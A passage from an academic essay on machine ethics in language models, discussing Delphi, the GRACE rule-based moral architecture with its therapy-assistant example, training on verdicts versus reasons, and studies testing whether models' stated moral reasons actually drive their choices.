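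So the true rate of contradiction is probably lower than the reported one. The library answers also show a different failure. One question included the utilitarian argument that rural branches would gain more from each extra pound than city branches would. Llama's answer appealed to social justice and everyone's inherent claim to information, and never compared the gains. The hint of utilitarianism was evidently too weak to make Llama reason as a utilitarian, so it is doubtful that the three questions in a set held the theory fixed. Repeating the test on larger models, with the theory named and defined, would measure consistency better.

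### Verdicts without a theory

Liwei Jiang and colleagues took the opposite approach with Delphi, released in 2021. They trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, 1.7 million everyday moral judgements from crowd workers, and gave it no theory to explain them. Its verdicts matched people's 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, which hadn't been trained on these judgements. That gap is poor evidence that current models need labelled verdicts, because base models in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiments did well on a sample from the same collection without any labels.

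Jiang and colleagues' 2025 journal article on Delphi also describes a hybrid that adds symbolic moral reasoning. According to *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026), the hybrid was more consistent than Delphi alone, handled cases designed to mislead it better, and used graphs of constraints that made its verdicts easier to interpret. Constraints can improve consistency by ruling out sets of conflicting judgements, but whether the remaining ones are right still depends on what the model learned from crowdsourced judgements.

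### Reasons and priorities as rules

Jahn and colleagues propose GRACE, a system that keeps moral rules outside the language model. Patrick Schramowski, one of its designers, also worked on the moral direction in BERT.

A moral module determines which types of action are permissible. A decision-making module, which contains the language model, chooses a specific action of a permitted type, and a guard blocks any action that isn't. A moral advisor, such as an expert committee, monitors the system and corrects it by giving reasons.

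The moral module stores a "reason theory" with three parts: kinds of fact that can count as reasons, default rules that link those facts to types of action, and a priority order for conflicts. Jahn and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules:

D(X) → protect X

W(X) → follow X

D(X) means that X is private information, and W(X) means that X is the patient's explicit wish. The rule about wishes has priority, so a patient can allow the assistant to share something private.

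Suppose a patient writes that they are going to the park to hurt themselves. The message contains a location, which is private, and no request. Only the privacy rule applies, so the assistant may not reveal where the patient is, and it does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then adds a third rule,

F(X) → report X

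where F(X) means that harm X is foreseeable, and gives it priority over privacy.

Now the patient sends a similar message but asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules apply. Reporting the danger conflicts with privacy, and the priority order ranks reporting higher. Reporting also conflicts with the patient's wish, but the order doesn't rank those two. The moral module therefore permits either reporting or respecting the wish, and leaves the choice to the decision-making module. If that module decides to call for help, the guard checks the number and can stop the call if it isn't an emergency line.

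Because the rules in this case are explicit, anyone can see why the assistant stayed silent the first time, which rule was missing and what the correction changed. But in the most dangerous situation, the rules leave the choice to the language model, whose reasoning is the part of the system that GRACE's designers consider opaque. The advisor could rank reporting above the patient's wishes, but that ranking would need exceptions too, since a competent adult may refuse many kinds of help.

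In the second case, the reporting rule overrides the privacy rule, which drops out of the permitted set. If the assistant then respects the patient's wish and reports nothing, privacy no longer conflicts with what it is doing, yet no rule in the set requires it to protect the location. On Ross's view, the duty of privacy would still count. Jahn and colleagues could fix this by recalculating which rules apply after each choice.

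The rules also depend on someone or something noticing the facts. "Harm is foreseeable" is easy to write as F(X) but hard to recognise in a message from a patient who is joking, exaggerating or hiding their plans. A learned model would probably have to recognise it, and if the model misread the message, even a perfect set of rules would fail. McDowell's point that moral skill lies mostly in noticing therefore applies to GRACE as well.

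The therapy assistant is a thought experiment. Two proof-of-concept programs apply the design to reinforcement learning and to language models, which suggests that it is feasible. Jahn and colleagues have not yet measured how reliably a system built this way follows its rules in new situations, how much less useful the design makes it, or how well it learns from human advisors.

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, proposes a related but untested design. A slow component would gather arguments from several moral perspectives, reject any option below a universal moral threshold and weigh the rest in light of local norms. It could accept more than one option. A fast component would learn from the slow one's output so it could respond in real time. Unlike GRACE, this design would use explicit reasoning as training data, and the fast component might learn the conclusions without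 the reasons.

### Training on verdicts or on reasons

Training on written principles and the reasons for them might help a model handle cases unlike its examples. A list of verdicts on broken promises doesn't show whether breaking the promise was wrong in itself or only because it disappointed someone, but a principle with an explanation could. According to *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025), teaching ethical values to a model is hard partly because they operate through pragmatics, where meaning depends on context as well as on the words. Examples with similar wording can therefore call for different verdicts.

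According to Kasat, Singh and colleagues' *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), An and Du found in 2025 that reinforcement learning on structured moral reasoning can improve a model's performance on cases outside its training distribution. This supports training on reasoning, but it doesn't show how much the principles contributed. The benefit might come from practice at orderly reasoning, as it seems to have in Huang and colleagues' experiment with prompts.

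A direct comparison would train several copies of one base model on the same cases, with about the same amount of text for each copy. One would train on verdicts alone, another on verdicts with reasons specific to each case, and another on verdicts with a general principle and an explanation of why it matters. The test cases should separate the principle from the features that usually accompany it, for example with a broken promise that disappoints nobody. If the copy trained on principles did better only on cases like those in training, it would probably have learned a more elaborate way to state the same verdicts.

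### Reciting a theory and using it

Kasat and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas and used language models to sort more than 600 answers by Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% for people. Asking a model to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference. They suspect that models mostly recite the language of mature moral reasoning because training rewards it, and they call this "moral ventriloquism".

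The high stages alone are weak evidence of recitation, because a model that reasoned well would also score highly. They also left little room for the philosopher prompt to raise the score. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues associate with lower stages. This mismatch is more worrying, but it is hard to interpret because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons rather than choices. In his best-known dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife, people at any stage may favour or oppose the theft. For most models, the stages of the reasons and choices were fairly closely associated.

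Chiu and colleagues tested more directly whether reasons affect choices by replacing a model's thinking trace with one written by an expert. When the expert argued for the model's original choice, GPT-oss-120B changed its choice in 2% of trials and DeepSeek-R1 in 9.6%. When the expert argued for the other option, the models changed their choices in 80.7% and 92.3% of trials, respectively. The trace clearly influences the answer, but a trace that argues for an option usually makes its conclusion obvious, so the model may follow the conclusion without using the reasons. Giving the model bad arguments for the same conclusion would help show whether it uses the reasons.

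Defenders of explicit reasons can reply that people can at least check a stated reason. In GRACE, the moral module computes the permitted actions from its rules, so those rules can't be a rationalisation added afterwards, although the language model may still choose among those actions on other grounds. With an ordinary language model, we have to check the reason by changing the case. Suppose a model approves of the hospital receptionist's silence and gives the hospital's promise of confidentiality as its reason. We can remove the promise and any rule of confidentiality, keep everything else the same and ask again. If the model still approves and now cites the daughter's distress, the promise was not necessary for its verdict. Both reasons may have supported the verdict from the start, as they might for a person. But if the model gives a new reason every time we remove the old one, even when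 nothing in the case favours silence any more, its verdict doesn't depend on the reasons it gives.
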